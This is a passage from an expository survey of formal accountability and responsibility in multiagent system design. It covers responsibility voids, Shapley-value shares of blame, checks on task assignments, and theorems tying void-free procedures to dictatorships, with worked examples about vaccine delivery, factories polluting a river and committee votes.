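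In one example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine, each enough for 1,000 patients. Agents a1, a2 and a3 can carry 5, 3 and 2 units. a1 can deliver all six with either a2 or a3, but a2 and a3 can carry only five between them. Agents a4, a5 and a6 give the injections and can handle 1, 5 and 5 units, so any two of them can inject all six.

A missed task is a harm in the sense used so far, because the designer marks as harms the states in which the deadline has passed and the vaccine has not arrived. A strategy for delivering on time is therefore a strategy for preventing the harm. The definition adds a record of who received the task, which replaces the list of eligible coalitions.

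### Weak and full accountability

Suppose a play has reached a state q in which a task was due. A team is *weakly accountable* for the task if it meets three conditions:

- The task is undelivered in q.
- The team had to deliver the task by q.
- The team received the task in some state of the play and, in that state or a later one, had a strategy to deliver it.

A team is *accountable* if it is weakly accountable and no smaller team within it is weakly accountable. Read literally, the third condition requires a strategy that makes the task true in q, which is impossible because the task is undelivered there. Sensibly read, it requires that the team could have delivered the task by the deadline.

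The third condition excuses a team that received the task too late. If {a1, a3} could have delivered in the morning but received the task only after a1's van had broken down, the team isn't accountable.

The condition on smaller teams applies only to those that received the task, because no other team can be weakly accountable. Suppose {a1, a2, a3} receives the task as one team, and a1 and a2 could have delivered without a3. All three are still accountable. The 2019 definition of backward responsibility would have excluded a3 as a surplus member. The 2021 paper also states that every team containing an accountable team is weakly accountable, but this holds only if the larger team received the task too.

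In *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues distinguish accountability from three other notions. Roughly, an agent is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome, and blameworthy if it also knew enough to do so. It is accountable if it failed at a task it was given and could have done, and sanctionable if it broke a norm that carries a penalty.

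### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm takes a model, a task, a finished play and the list of teams that had to deliver the task by the last state. If the task is true in that state, the algorithm returns an empty list. Otherwise, for each team, it goes back through the earlier states of the play and uses a model checker to test whether the team could have delivered the task from each one. It lists the team as weakly accountable if the team could have done so from at least one of them.

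The running time is proportional to the product of the length of the play, the number of teams that received the task, the number of transitions in the model, and the length of the formula for the task. A program can avoid repeating the test for each state of the play, since one run of the model checker labels every state in the model. The method is fast because it tests only the teams that received the task, but the number of transitions can still be very large, as in the void check.

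Yazdanpanah and colleagues state that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time and is as hard as any other problem that can. Their proof shows only that it can be solved in polynomial time. Its hardness follows from the known hardness of deciding whether a team can enforce an outcome. For any game and any team, we can add a first state in which a member of the team either starts the game or gives up, and assign the task of winning to this team alone. If the member gives up, the team is accountable for that play exactly when it could have won the game.

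The algorithm departs from the definition in two ways. It doesn't check when a team received the task, so it would return {a1, a3} in the example of the broken van. Ignoring states before the one in which the team received the task fixes this. The algorithm also returns all weakly accountable teams, so a program must then remove every team that contains a smaller team on the list.

### Dividing accountability among the members

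The 2021 paper uses "void" in a different sense from the one defined at the start. Its "accountability void" occurs when a team of several agents, or more than one team, is accountable for a missed task but each member's share of the accountability is undefined.

The paper's method for dividing accountability has two steps. If there are k accountable teams, each team receives a value of 1/k. The members of a team then split its value equally, and an agent's share is the sum of what it gets from all its teams:

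share(a) = the sum of 1 / (k × |Γ|) over all accountable teams Γ that contain a

Here |Γ| is the number of agents in Γ. Suppose the delivery task goes to both {a1, a2} and {a1, a3}, so that one team can back up the other, and the vaccine does not arrive. Both teams are accountable, each with a value of 1/2. Agent a1 gets 1/4 from each team, for a share of 1/2, while a2 and a3 get 1/4 each. Agents a2 and a3 have equal shares, although a2 can carry more, because either of them would have supplied the one unit that a1 could not carry.

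These shares are Shapley values of a game in which a group is worth 1/k for every accountable team it wholly contains. If agents join a group one at a time in random order, the group gains a team's 1/k when the team's last member joins. Each of the team's m members is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/(k × m) on average. An agent's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from each team, so the program needs only one division per team, whereas the general method in the previous section goes through every group of the other agents.

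Part of this saving comes from the choice of game. In 2019, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues divided responsibility for the king's death among the four leaders. Their shares matched a game in which a group has the full value if it contains at least one responsible group. Applied to the vaccine, that game gives a1 a share of 2/3, and a2 and a3 1/6 each. In the 2019 game, a group that contains one able team gains nothing by adding another, whereas in the 2021 game each team adds its own value.

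The table gives the shares if the vaccine does not arrive, for six ways of assigning the delivery task in the initial state.

| Teams that received the task | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4, a5 and a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{a1, a2} and {a1, a3}** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **{a1, a2} and {a1, a2, a3}** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **{a1, a2, a3}** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **All six agents as one team** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 each |
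| **{a2, a3}** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Nobody** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a3 has no share because {a1, a2} is a smaller accountable team. A program that didn't remove larger teams would give a3 a share of 1/6. In the fourth row, three injection specialists bear half the accountability for a delivery they could not have helped with.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues list four fairness properties of these shares. The first, that the shares always add up to 1, holds only if at least one team is accountable. In the last two rows no team is accountable, so the shares add up to 0. The method can therefore determine how much each member of an accountable team has to answer for, but it cannot fill a void, where nobody answers for a harm.

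The symmetry property also needs a correction. As printed, it requires two agents to have equal shares if every accountable team that contains the first also contains the second. In the first row, every team that contains a2 also contains a1, yet a1's share is twice as large. The property holds if the condition applies in both directions.

The shares also ignore what the agents did. Suppose a1 arrives with five units while a2 and a3 stay at home. The delivery is one unit short, both teams are accountable, and a1 still bears half. A test that holds the other agents' actions fixed, like the one for passive responsibility described earlier, would pick out a2 and a3, because either could have completed the delivery. Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Oriented Accountability in Autonomous Systems*, suggest using degrees of accountability to trace a failure to particular components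 and decide which to repair first. In this example, that would put a1 first, although it was the only agent that delivered anything.

### Checking the assignments before deployment

The algorithm examines a play that has already happened, but a designer can apply the same definition to every play the model allows. The design passes if, on every path where a task is not delivered by its deadline, some team received the task and could still have delivered it then or at a later point. To check this, a program first adds to each state a record of which teams hold which tasks. It then runs the same search as for voids, but labels a state only if some team holds the task there and can still deliver it.

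A simpler test is sufficient for a pass. It requires that every path to the deadline include a state in which some team receives the task, and that each team be able to deliver the task from the state in which it receives it. If a team then fails to deliver, it is weakly accountable, and either that team or a smaller one within it is accountable. The 2021 paper calls an assignment *suitable* if it meets the second condition.

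Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2020), in *Task Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, use the same word for a weaker condition, that all the agents together can achieve the overall goal. They also call an assignment *valid* if the goal is achieved whenever every team does its task. Giving the delivery to {a2, a3} meets both conditions, because the six agents together can complete the project and the vaccine would arrive if a2 and a3 delivered it. But a2 and a3 cannot carry six units, so no team would be accountable for a missed delivery.

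A design can fail the check for three reasons:

- *Nobody received the task.* Suppose the vaccine must stay cold on the way and no agent has the job of monitoring its temperature. The check finds this only if keeping the vaccine cold is on the list of tasks, so the designer should compare that list with the list of harms.
- *The team that received the task could not do it.* It may lack the capacity, like a2 and a3, or have received the task too late.
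- *The duty lapsed.* The design assigns a task in a state that the system never reaches.

In the 2021 paper's example of a lapsed duty, the team {a1, a3} receives the task in the initial state of delivering the vaccine in the next step. The team {a4, a5} is to receive the task of injecting it once it has arrived. But a1 and a3 do nothing, so the vaccine never arrives and {a4, a5} never receives its task. The team {a1, a3} is accountable for the missing delivery, and no team is accountable for the missing injections.

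Assigning the injections to {a4, a5} at the start does not help. If the vaccine never arrives, a4 and a5 never reach a state in which they can be sure of injecting it, so they are not accountable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider giving both tasks to all six agents at the start, which makes the whole group weakly accountable for both. Since no smaller team received either task, the group is also accountable under their definition, and each agent has a share of 1/6. A team of a1, one other carrier and two injectors could also complete both tasks.

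How much a lapse matters depends on why it happened. When {a1, a3} fail to deliver, someone is accountable for the event that made the injections impossible, and many designers would accept this. If the delivery task had gone to {a2, a3}, patients would go without vaccine and nobody would be accountable for the delivery or the injections. A designer who wants to catch such cases can add a task stated in terms of the patients, such as "6,000 patients are vaccinated by the deadline".

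The check should also run task by task. The 2021 paper calls a team accountable for a project only if it is accountable for every task in the project. If carriers and injectors hold separate tasks, no team can be accountable for the whole project, even when each task has a team that could deliver it.

The 2021 definition assumes that the agents always know the current state. Suppose the vaccine has gone to one of two clinics, and a4 and a5 must choose a clinic without knowing which one has it. Under that definition, they had a strategy because they could have gone to the right clinic. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require a uniform strategy, but "go to the east clinic" is uniform and succeeds if the vaccine is there. To excuse a team that had to guess, the designer must require known ability, as with the rescuer at the safe.

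### Accountability as a duty to explain

Research on organisations of software agents often treats accountability as a duty to give an account of what happened. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) models it as an agreement between two agents. Once a stated condition holds, the first agent must report to the second on a given process if asked. The agreement does not oblige the first agent to complete the process. An account is a sequence of relevant events, so it could show that a1 had arrived with five units and that a2 and a3 had not come. The shares do not include this information.

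Baldoni and colleagues use a yoghurt production line as an example. A robotic arm takes a cup, a sensor enables the filler, the filler fills the cup and a packager puts on the lid. A supervisor must account to the user for the whole line and collects reports from the agents in charge of each step. If the lids run out, the supervisor receives a report and is responsible for ordering more. They prove that defining the agreements this way ensures a chain of reports for every part of the process.

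They also define *responsibility coverage*, which requires every elementary step to have an agent in charge. This rules out tasks that nobody received, but not tasks assigned to an agent that cannot do them. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2019), in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, note that taking on a responsibility does not imply having the capability to fulfil it. They add a design condition, *accountability fitting*, under which an agent that owes an account of some result must also have accepted responsibility for something that can bring the result about. The agent declares this acceptance, and nobody verifies it in advance. If the agent lacks the capability, its account should reveal this afterwards.

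Duties can lapse on the yoghurt line too, because Baldoni and colleagues withdraw an agreement when its condition becomes impossible. The supervisor may ask the filler about filling a cup only after the arm has taken the cup and the sensor has enabled the filler. If the arm fails permanently, the supervisor loses this right. The user can still demand an account of production as a whole, because that agreement is unconditional. In the vaccination project, a coordinator with a similar unconditional duty from the start would have to explain the missing injections, even though no team is accountable for them under the 2021 definition.

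*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a stricter principle for impossible tasks, from earlier work by Baldoni's group. An agent that accepts a goal may state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and the organisation agrees, the agent is accountable for the failure, because it declared an impossible goal possible. Under this principle, a2 and a3 might be accountable for the failed delivery, which they accepted but could never have made, whereas the 2021 definition excuses them. The stricter principle seems fair if the agents knew their own capacity, but harsh if only the designer could have added up the units.

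Cranefield and Oren treat accountability as a process. After a failure, one agent asks another for an account, the two discuss it, and the first reaches a judgment and may order a remedy. They leave determining who was responsible to other research, so an ability-based check could identify the agents to question. For this to work, the system has to record when each team received its task. Cranefield and Oren would also have agents record the options they considered and why they chose as they did.

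In a fictional example, a ground robot has to bring supplies to an earthquake zone. It gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that a norm allows such requests only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies.

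Whether the robot is accountable under the 2021 definition depends on the model. If a survey would have revealed the obstacle in time and the model includes the request among the robot's actions, the robot had a strategy to deliver. If the model leaves out actions that norms forbid, the robot may have had no such strategy, and the late delivery may have no accountable agent. The designer has to decide in advance whether forbidden actions count, because that choice can determine whether the design passes the check.

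The wording of a task matters for the same reason. Cranefield and Oren mention a city council that maintains its storm drains to handle a storm expected once in 20 years, but not one expected once in 100. A team told to prevent all flooding would never be accountable, because no team can guarantee that. A team can guarantee that the drains will cope with the smaller storm, so it is accountable if it neglects them.

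In the earthquake example, the operator also tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance checks, and a few days later several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor then introduces a rule that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance. Each of these remedies changes who has which task or what agents may do, so the designer has to run the check again after each.

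## The price of always having one responsible agent

A design can pass the check and still leave several agents to blame for one harm, or a different agent for each part of it. A designer may therefore want a stronger guarantee, such as exactly one agent responsible for whatever happens. Philosophers and logicians have proved several theorems about such guarantees. Most imply that there is an agent who can settle the outcome alone, either from the start or at some step on every path.

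### Voids, diffusion, fragmentation and many hands

Voids leave nobody responsible, and diffusion leaves several agents responsible for the same harm. Braham and van Hees also describe *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of one outcome.

In Braham and van Hees's example, an economics department has to choose between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks it in his favour. Under their criterion, a person is responsible for a feature of the outcome if she contributed to it and had an option that made her less likely to contribute. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she could have voted for Charlie, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring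 of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature.

Responsibility voids, diffusion and fragmentation can each lie behind what Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for them. Thompson's phrase describes the difficulty an investigator faces, while the other three terms describe what the investigator may find.

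### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a committee of three votes separately on each of three criteria and hires a candidate if a majority finds her good enough on every one.

| | Research | Teaching | Administration | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | no | yes | yes | reject |
| **Member 2** | yes | no | yes | reject |
| **Member 3** | yes | yes | no | reject |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | hire |

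In an example of the discursive dilemma, a three-member committee hires a candidate whom every member wants to reject. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible for such a decision, because everybody opposed it.

Braham and van Hees disagree that this is a void. Each member cast two votes that helped the candidate and could have voted against her on every criterion. The case is a void only if voting against one's honest opinion is not a reasonable option, and they think it can be reasonable, at least in committees.

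Under the test of preventive ability, there is a void, but for a different reason. One member cannot stop the hiring, even by voting no three times, if the other two vote yes three times. Any two members can stop it by voting no on the same criterion, so the procedure passes if pairs are eligible.

Responsibility for the committee's findings is also fragmented. Member 1 is responsible for the findings on teaching and administration but not for the one on research, where he voted no. Each of the other members is responsible for a different pair of findings.

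### Avoiding voids and fragmentation together

Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation has a dictator, a person who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. The result covers every finite game with at least three outcomes, though later papers describe it as a result about the discursive dilemma. It uses their own criterion of responsibility, not the test of preventive ability. Every set of outcomes counts as a feature, so "Ben or Charlie gets the job" is one, and somebody must be responsible for each feature of the actual outcome.

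The proof also assumes that whichever option makes a person most likely to contribute to an outcome makes her least likely to contribute to its opposite. Braham and van Hees concede that it may be hard to establish exactly when this holds.

A person *aims at* x if she picks the option most likely to make her contribute to x. By the assumption, she is then not responsible for the feature "not x". Without voids or fragmentation, anyone who is responsible for something must be responsible for every feature of the outcome. So in every play, some person must be responsible for all features of the outcome, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for anything. Therefore, if everyone aims at x, the outcome is x. With more work, Braham and van Hees show that if a group aims at x, everyone else aims at something else and x still results, then the group can force x.

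Suppose the smallest group that can force x has at least two members, one of whom is Ida. Let Ida aim at y, the rest of her group at x, and everyone outside the group at z.

- The outcome must be x, y or z, since any other would let everybody off for some feature.
- It cannot be x, because the group could then force x without Ida, and it was the smallest that could.
- It cannot be z, because the outsiders could then force z, and Ida's group can force x.

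So the outcome is y, and Ida can force y alone. If she then aims at x and everyone else at z, similar reasoning shows that the outcome is x and that she can force x alone. This contradicts the assumption that the smallest group had at least two members. Each outcome therefore has someone who can force it alone. Two people cannot each be able to force a different outcome, so the same person can force them all.

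The argument requires at least three possible outcomes. With only two, the conclusion fails. If three people decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, everyone on the winning side contributed to the result and could have voted the other way, so there is no void as long as they thought their votes might matter. There is also no fragmentation, because there is only one feature to be responsible for, and nobody is a dictator.

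The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it guarantees only that some play has a void or fragmentation, and the agents may never reach that play. Many features are also irrelevant, such as whether the person hired is bald, although Braham and van Hees reply that their proof does not use all of them.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than a void or a dictator. They illustrate one drawback of this choice with the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had a majority there. On their account, people who voted for Nader are responsible for Bush's victory, because voting for Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Most of these voters were far from Bush politically, so they are responsible for a result that went against their values. They could have avoided this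 only by voting for Gore, which would have made them responsible for Nader's defeat.

Fragmentation is usually tolerable for a designer with a list of harms, because the void check covers each harm separately and allows a different agent to be responsible for each.

### Avoiding voids whichever way the decision goes

Under the stricter test of preventive ability, a procedure without voids must have a dictator, even if the designer accepts fragmentation. Naumov and Tao study procedures that end in yes or no, where agents may act in turn or at the same time and always know the current state. They prove that every outcome, yes or no, has a responsible agent if and only if the procedure is an elected dictatorship, meaning that every path includes a step at which one agent could guarantee either result.

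If every path has a dictator, then every outcome has a responsible agent, because the dictator on the path taken could have guaranteed the opposite outcome. For the converse, suppose that every outcome has a responsible agent but some path has no dictator. At the first step on this path where any agent can guarantee an outcome, say Eve can guarantee a yes. She is not a dictator, so she cannot also guarantee a no.

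From that step, the play can continue so that Eve can always guarantee a yes but never a no, and it then ends in a yes. Nobody else could have guaranteed a no from that step on, since Eve could have guaranteed a yes, and before that step nobody could guarantee anything. So nobody is responsible for this yes, which contradicts the supposition.

The result does not extend to three options. Suppose a manager strikes one of three candidates off a shortlist and a colleague picks one of the remaining two. Whoever gets the job, the manager could have struck that candidate off, so there is no void. But the manager cannot force any result, and the colleague cannot choose the candidate the manager struck off. Naumov and Tao give a similar example.

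When agents see only part of the state, Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. Two versions of elected dictatorship then matter:

- In an *epistemic* one, there is a step on every path at which some agent knows how to guarantee a yes and knows how to guarantee a no.
- In a *semi-epistemic* one, there is a step on every path at which some agent knows how to guarantee one of the two results and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing which strategy it is.

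Every elected epistemic dictatorship is void-free, and every void-free design is an elected semi-epistemic dictatorship. Neither statement is true in reverse.

Drawing straws shows how a semi-epistemic dictatorship can have a void. In 2017, two candidates for Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws to decide the winner. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a winning and a losing straw, and Bob either draws one or gives up the race. He knows he can lose by giving up. He also has a winning strategy, drawing the right straw, but he doesn't know which straw that is. If he draws the losing straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

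In a variant of their other counterexample, the design has no voids, but on some path nobody knows how to guarantee both results. A clerk sends an application to Bob or Carol. Carol approves or rejects it, but the applications she rejects also go to Bob, who cannot revive them or tell them from live ones. Bob can approve an application at once, keep it for a closer look that reveals whether it is live, or pass it to a director who can tell. Whoever then has a live application decides on it.

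If Bob approves a live application at once, he is responsible, because he knew how to guarantee a rejection by keeping the application and then rejecting it. But he did not know how to guarantee an approval, since Carol might already have rejected it. Every other ending also has a responsible agent, either Carol, the director, or Bob after his closer look.

Naumov and Tao conclude that a designer who wants neither voids nor dictators must consider other forms of responsibility. Shi has a partial result using one such form, responsibility for seeing to an outcome. In her definition, an agent sees to an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and made the choice that settled it. When two agents act in turn, at least one of them is responsible for any outcome that was not certain, either for seeing to it or in the counterfactual sense, because whenever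 one agent cannot force a result, the other can prevent it.

This can fail when there is a third agent. In the Montana case, the legislature might take away the board's veto, so the board could not guarantee at the start that it would be able to refuse. As a result, when it did refuse, nobody was responsible in either sense.

### Avoiding diffusion

A designer who worries about agents blaming one another may instead want to rule out diffusion, where two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study agents who act in turn, see all earlier actions, and choose between two or more alternatives. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

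Their examples are historical ways of making laws, with each institution treated as one agent.

| Procedure | Dictator from the start | Nobody responsible | Two agents responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Articles of Confederation:** Congress decides | Congress | never | never |
| **US Constitution:** Congress can override the President's veto | Congress | never | when a vetoed bill fails |
| **Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut as colonies:** the King can veto the Assembly's bills | none | when the Assembly rejects a bill | when a bill becomes law |

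If Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him. So having a dictator doesn't rule out diffusion of responsibility, although ruling it out requires a dictator, or at least an elected one. In the three colonies, the Assembly's refusal is a responsibility void for the same reason as the clemency board's.

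To prove the theorem, Naumov and Tao shrink the tree of possible plays as far as they can without changing anyone's power, for instance by merging successive choices by the same agent. Suppose one agent in the reduced tree could take a branch on which some outcome never occurs, but takes another branch, where a different agent makes the final choice and picks that outcome over an alternative. Both could have prevented the outcome, so both are responsible. To avoid this shared responsibility, every final choice has to include all the outcomes, which makes whoever chooses a dictator at that point. With two agents, one of them can always make sure of reaching such a position first.

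A procedure with three agents can avoid both diffusion of responsibility and an agent who is a dictator from the start. In a hypothetical example, the Assembly sends a bill to the Governor or directly to the King. If the Governor gets it, he returns it to the Assembly for a final vote or passes it to the King. Whoever receives the bill last decides alone, but at the start no one can be sure of getting that decision.

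When three people decide by majority vote on paper ballots, they choose at the same time, so none of them is ever responsible for the outcome. The vote is therefore free of diffusion without a dictator, but every outcome is a void.

### When only the harm matters

The theorem that ties void-free procedures to elected dictatorships requires a responsible agent whichever way a decision goes, whereas the check requires one only when harm occurs. Either factory on the river can save the fish and neither can kill them alone, so every death has a responsible agent and there is no dictator. If the fish live, there is also a void, because nobody could have guaranteed their death, but designers don't need to close it. Avoiding voids for a harm requires that every path to it include an agent with a veto, which is much less than the power to decide.

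The problem returns when either choice can do harm. Suppose the designer of a clemency procedure counts both keeping an innocent prisoner in prison and freeing a murderer as harms. The prisoner's guilt does not change what the board and the governor can do, so the procedure needs a responsible agent for every refusal and every release. By Naumov and Tao's theorem, only an elected dictatorship has one. Drug approval raises the same difficulty, because a regulator can approve a dangerous drug or reject a useful one. A designer who does not want to concentrate power can allow pairs or committees to be held responsible instead.

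Jiang and Naumov point out that many non-trivial designs leave exactly one agent responsible for each harm, avoiding both voids and diffusion. In their setting, where each agent acts once in a fixed order, these designs still concentrate power. As noted earlier, the outcome is settled once the first agent who could guarantee safety has acted. On a path to harm, this agent could therefore guarantee safety with one action and harm with another. This makes it a dictator over that harm, although a different agent may have this power on another path.

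When agents choose simultaneously, exactly one agent can be responsible for every bad outcome even though no agent can force one. Suppose that A writes half of a data set in format 1 or format 2, or writes nothing, while B writes the other half at the same time in one of the two formats. The data is corrupted only if A writes in a different format from B. A is responsible for every corrupted file, because A could have prevented the corruption by writing nothing. B is never responsible, because either of B's formats might clash with A's. Neither agent can force a corruption, because the result also depends on the other's choice.

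### Responsibility for the void

Another way to find a single responsible agent without making anyone a dictator is to ask who could have prevented the void itself. Jiang and Naumov say that such an agent has *second-order* responsibility. The agent only had to be able to ensure that somebody would be responsible if harm occurred, not to prevent the harm. If nobody has second-order responsibility either, the play is a second-order void, and an agent who could have prevented that void has third-order responsibility.

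They illustrate this with a conference submission that nobody reviews. If a reviewer received the paper, that reviewer is responsible. If nobody received it, the programme chair is second-order responsible for not assigning it. If the chair fell ill and nobody took over, there is a second-order void.

In the paper's main example, three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kg of pollutant that they could dump in a river. It takes only 15 kg to kill the fish, so any one factory can do it alone. A decides first whether to dump, then B, then C, and each sees what the earlier ones did. The fish die in seven of the eight plays.

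- If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary sense, since holding back would have saved the fish.
- If A holds back and B dumps, nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might have dumped. But if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths, so B is second-order responsible.
- If A dumps, nobody is responsible even at the second order. Holding back would not have ruled out a void, because B might have dumped. It would have ensured that B or C was responsible at the first or second order, so A is third-order responsible.

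Six of the seven deadly plays are ordinary voids, four are second-order voids, and none is a third-order void.

Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, there is never an n-th-order void as long as the harm is avoidable. The proof works backwards from the last agent. Because the harm is avoidable, there is a harmless play, and if the actual play ends in harm, some agent departed from that play. If only the last agent departed, it could have prevented the harm. If the second-to-last agent was the first to depart, it could have kept to the harmless play, and any harm would then have been the last agent's responsibility. It could therefore have prevented a void, so somebody is responsible at the first or second order. Each step back towards the first agent adds at most one order.

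Shi's earlier theorem shows that the voids disappear by order N, where N is the number of possible endings minus one. For ten agents with two actions each, that bound is order 1,023, while Jiang and Naumov's is order 10. Shi's bound has to be looser because an agent in her games may act several times.

Fewer orders of responsibility are often enough. Suppose A has 20 kg to dump and B and C have 10 kg each, so the fish die if A dumps or if both B and C do. When B and C kill the fish, both are responsible in the ordinary sense. When A dumps, there is a responsibility void, but A could have prevented the void by not dumping. Second-order responsibility therefore covers every case in this example.

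Deciding whether responsibility up to order d is enough to leave no voids is Π₂ₔ₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two alternating blocks of quantifiers. The hardness proof uses 2d + 1 agents. If d is at least the number of agents, the question becomes much easier, because the answer is yes whenever the harm is avoidable.

The method depends on agents acting in turn. Neither of the two friends who went to different places could have prevented their missed meeting, so neither could have prevented the void, which remains at every order.

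### Blaming the group or the first mover

The usual alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. The two approaches give different answers for the three factories.

| Who dumps | Responsible group | Responsible individual |
|---|---|---|
| **C only** | C | C, first order |
| **B, with or without C** | B and C | B, second order |
| **A, with or without the others** | A, B and C | A, third order |

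Jiang and Naumov favour higher-order responsibility because it falls on one factory and B and C cannot blame each other. The table supports this view most clearly when A alone dumps. Higher-order responsibility then falls only on A, but group responsibility also includes B and C, which did nothing wrong, because at the start only all three factories together could have guaranteed that the fish would live.

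If all three dump, the result looks less fair. They all dumped the same amount of pollutant, but only A is responsible, because A went first. In the opposite order, only C would be. One defense is that the fish were already doomed when B and C decided. But when B and C built up their waste, they did not know that A would dump, and nothing in their conduct suggests that they would have spared the fish. A rule that clears them gives factories a reason to wait for somebody else to pollute first.

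Higher-order responsibility does not always avoid diffusion either. In the Montana case, Shi finds both the legislature and the board responsible for the void, the board because supporting the petition would also have left the decision to the governor. The two can blame each other, as two factories can. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

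Being responsible for a harm also differs from being responsible for the lack of a culprit, which is second-order responsibility. B can avoid second-order responsibility by holding back, even if C then kills the fish. An agent that cares only about its own record can therefore protect it by making sure that another agent makes the final decision.

Blaming an agent for leaving nobody else responsible is reasonable when the agent's job is to assign decisions. Shi suggests that an ordinary void often means that managers failed to assign tasks in an accountable way, and that a second-order void often means that the leadership failed to define the managers' roles. A programme chair who leaves a paper without a reviewer has likewise failed at the chair's job. Factory A had no such job. It may well deserve blame for dumping enough into the river to kill the fish, but not for leaving nobody else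 responsible for their deaths.

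## Repairing a design that fails the check

Accepting more coalitions can turn a failed check into a pass, but it doesn't change the system. A repair alters the model by changing the order in which agents act, the actions available to them, what they can see, or who can overrule whom. Any of these changes can create a responsibility void for another harm on the list, so the designer has to run the whole check again.

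### Acting in turn

Ann, Bob and Charles lost their place in the salsa competition because they chose costumes without seeing one another's choices. The team needed Ann to wear the same colour as one of the men. Jiang and Naumov repair the design by letting the dancers choose one after another. Whoever goes last can save the team, because Ann can match either man and either man can match her. Every order therefore removes the responsibility void, but the orders differ in who else could have saved the team.

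| Order of choosing | Responsible for a disqualification |
|---|---|
| **Ann, Bob, Charles** | Bob and Charles |
| **Ann, Charles, Bob** | Bob and Charles |
| **Bob, Ann, Charles** | Ann and Charles |
| **Charles, Ann, Bob** | Ann and Bob |
| **Bob, Charles, Ann** | Ann |
| **Charles, Bob, Ann** | Ann |

A man who chooses after Ann can match her, so he is responsible for any disqualification that follows. If both men choose before Ann, neither can guarantee that disqualification is avoided, because Ann could wear a colour that neither has picked. She is then the only responsible agent, and the design has neither a void nor diffusion.

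Letting agents act in turn never creates a void if each agent acts once and doesn't randomise. An action that guaranteed safety when everyone chose at once still guarantees it when others can see it, and agents who act later gain information. For the same reason, as Jiang and Naumov note, no order can remove diffusion that already exists when everyone chooses at once. If two factories could each have saved the fish when choosing at once, each still can when they act in turn. The argument fails for agents who randomise. If A chooses a format by tossing a coin, the risk of a mismatch stays at 50% only if B can't see the result.

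Changing the order in which the agents act cannot close the void in the clemency case, because the board and the governor can each cause the harm by refusing, whatever the other does. The same is true of any system where two agents can each cause the harm whatever the others do. If the one who acts first causes it, nobody could have guaranteed safety beforehand, because the other could still have caused the harm, and afterwards it is too late. Every order therefore leaves a void.

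Having the agents act in order can still reduce the number of voids. In a two-factory version of Jiang and Naumov's pollution example, either factory, A or B, can kill the fish by dumping alone. If they act at the same time, all three plays in which somebody dumps are voids. If B acts second and sees what A did, B is responsible when only B dumps, which leaves voids in the two plays where A dumps. Jiang and Naumov then use second-order responsibility, which changes who counts as responsible without changing the design.

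If agents A and B each choose a format for half of a data set, letting B see A's choice first is enough to repair the design. B can then match it, so B alone is responsible for any mismatch. This takes longer because B can't start until A has chosen, and a chain of ten such agents would have nine waits. Jiang and Naumov point out that road traffic already works this way. Give-way signs, the time of arrival at a junction and the rule of priority to the right all determine which driver decides first, so a specific driver can be held responsible after an accident. The priority rule fails when cars arrive from all four directions at once, because every driver then has somebody on the right.

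### Forbidding some actions

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) repairs voids with laws. In its example, three factories share a river. Each must dump pollutant on one day of every three, chosen independently, and the fish die if all three choose the same day. Three of the 27 possible schedules kill the fish, and each of these is a void because whichever day a factory chooses, the other two may choose it too.

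A law in this model is a list of forbidden actions, and agents may take any action that isn't on it. Shi and Naumov call a law *useful* if no harm can occur as long as everyone obeys. They also accept laws under which harm remains possible, provided somebody is responsible for it in one of two ways:

- An agent is *legally responsible* if the harm occurred and the agent's action broke the law.
- An agent is *counterfactually responsible* if the harm occurred, nobody broke the law, and the agent had a *safe action*, meaning a lawful action that rules out the harm as long as the others obey.

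A law is void-free if every harm has an agent who is responsible in either sense. The table lists five laws, from the strictest to no law. In the table, a1 means that factory a dumps on day 1.

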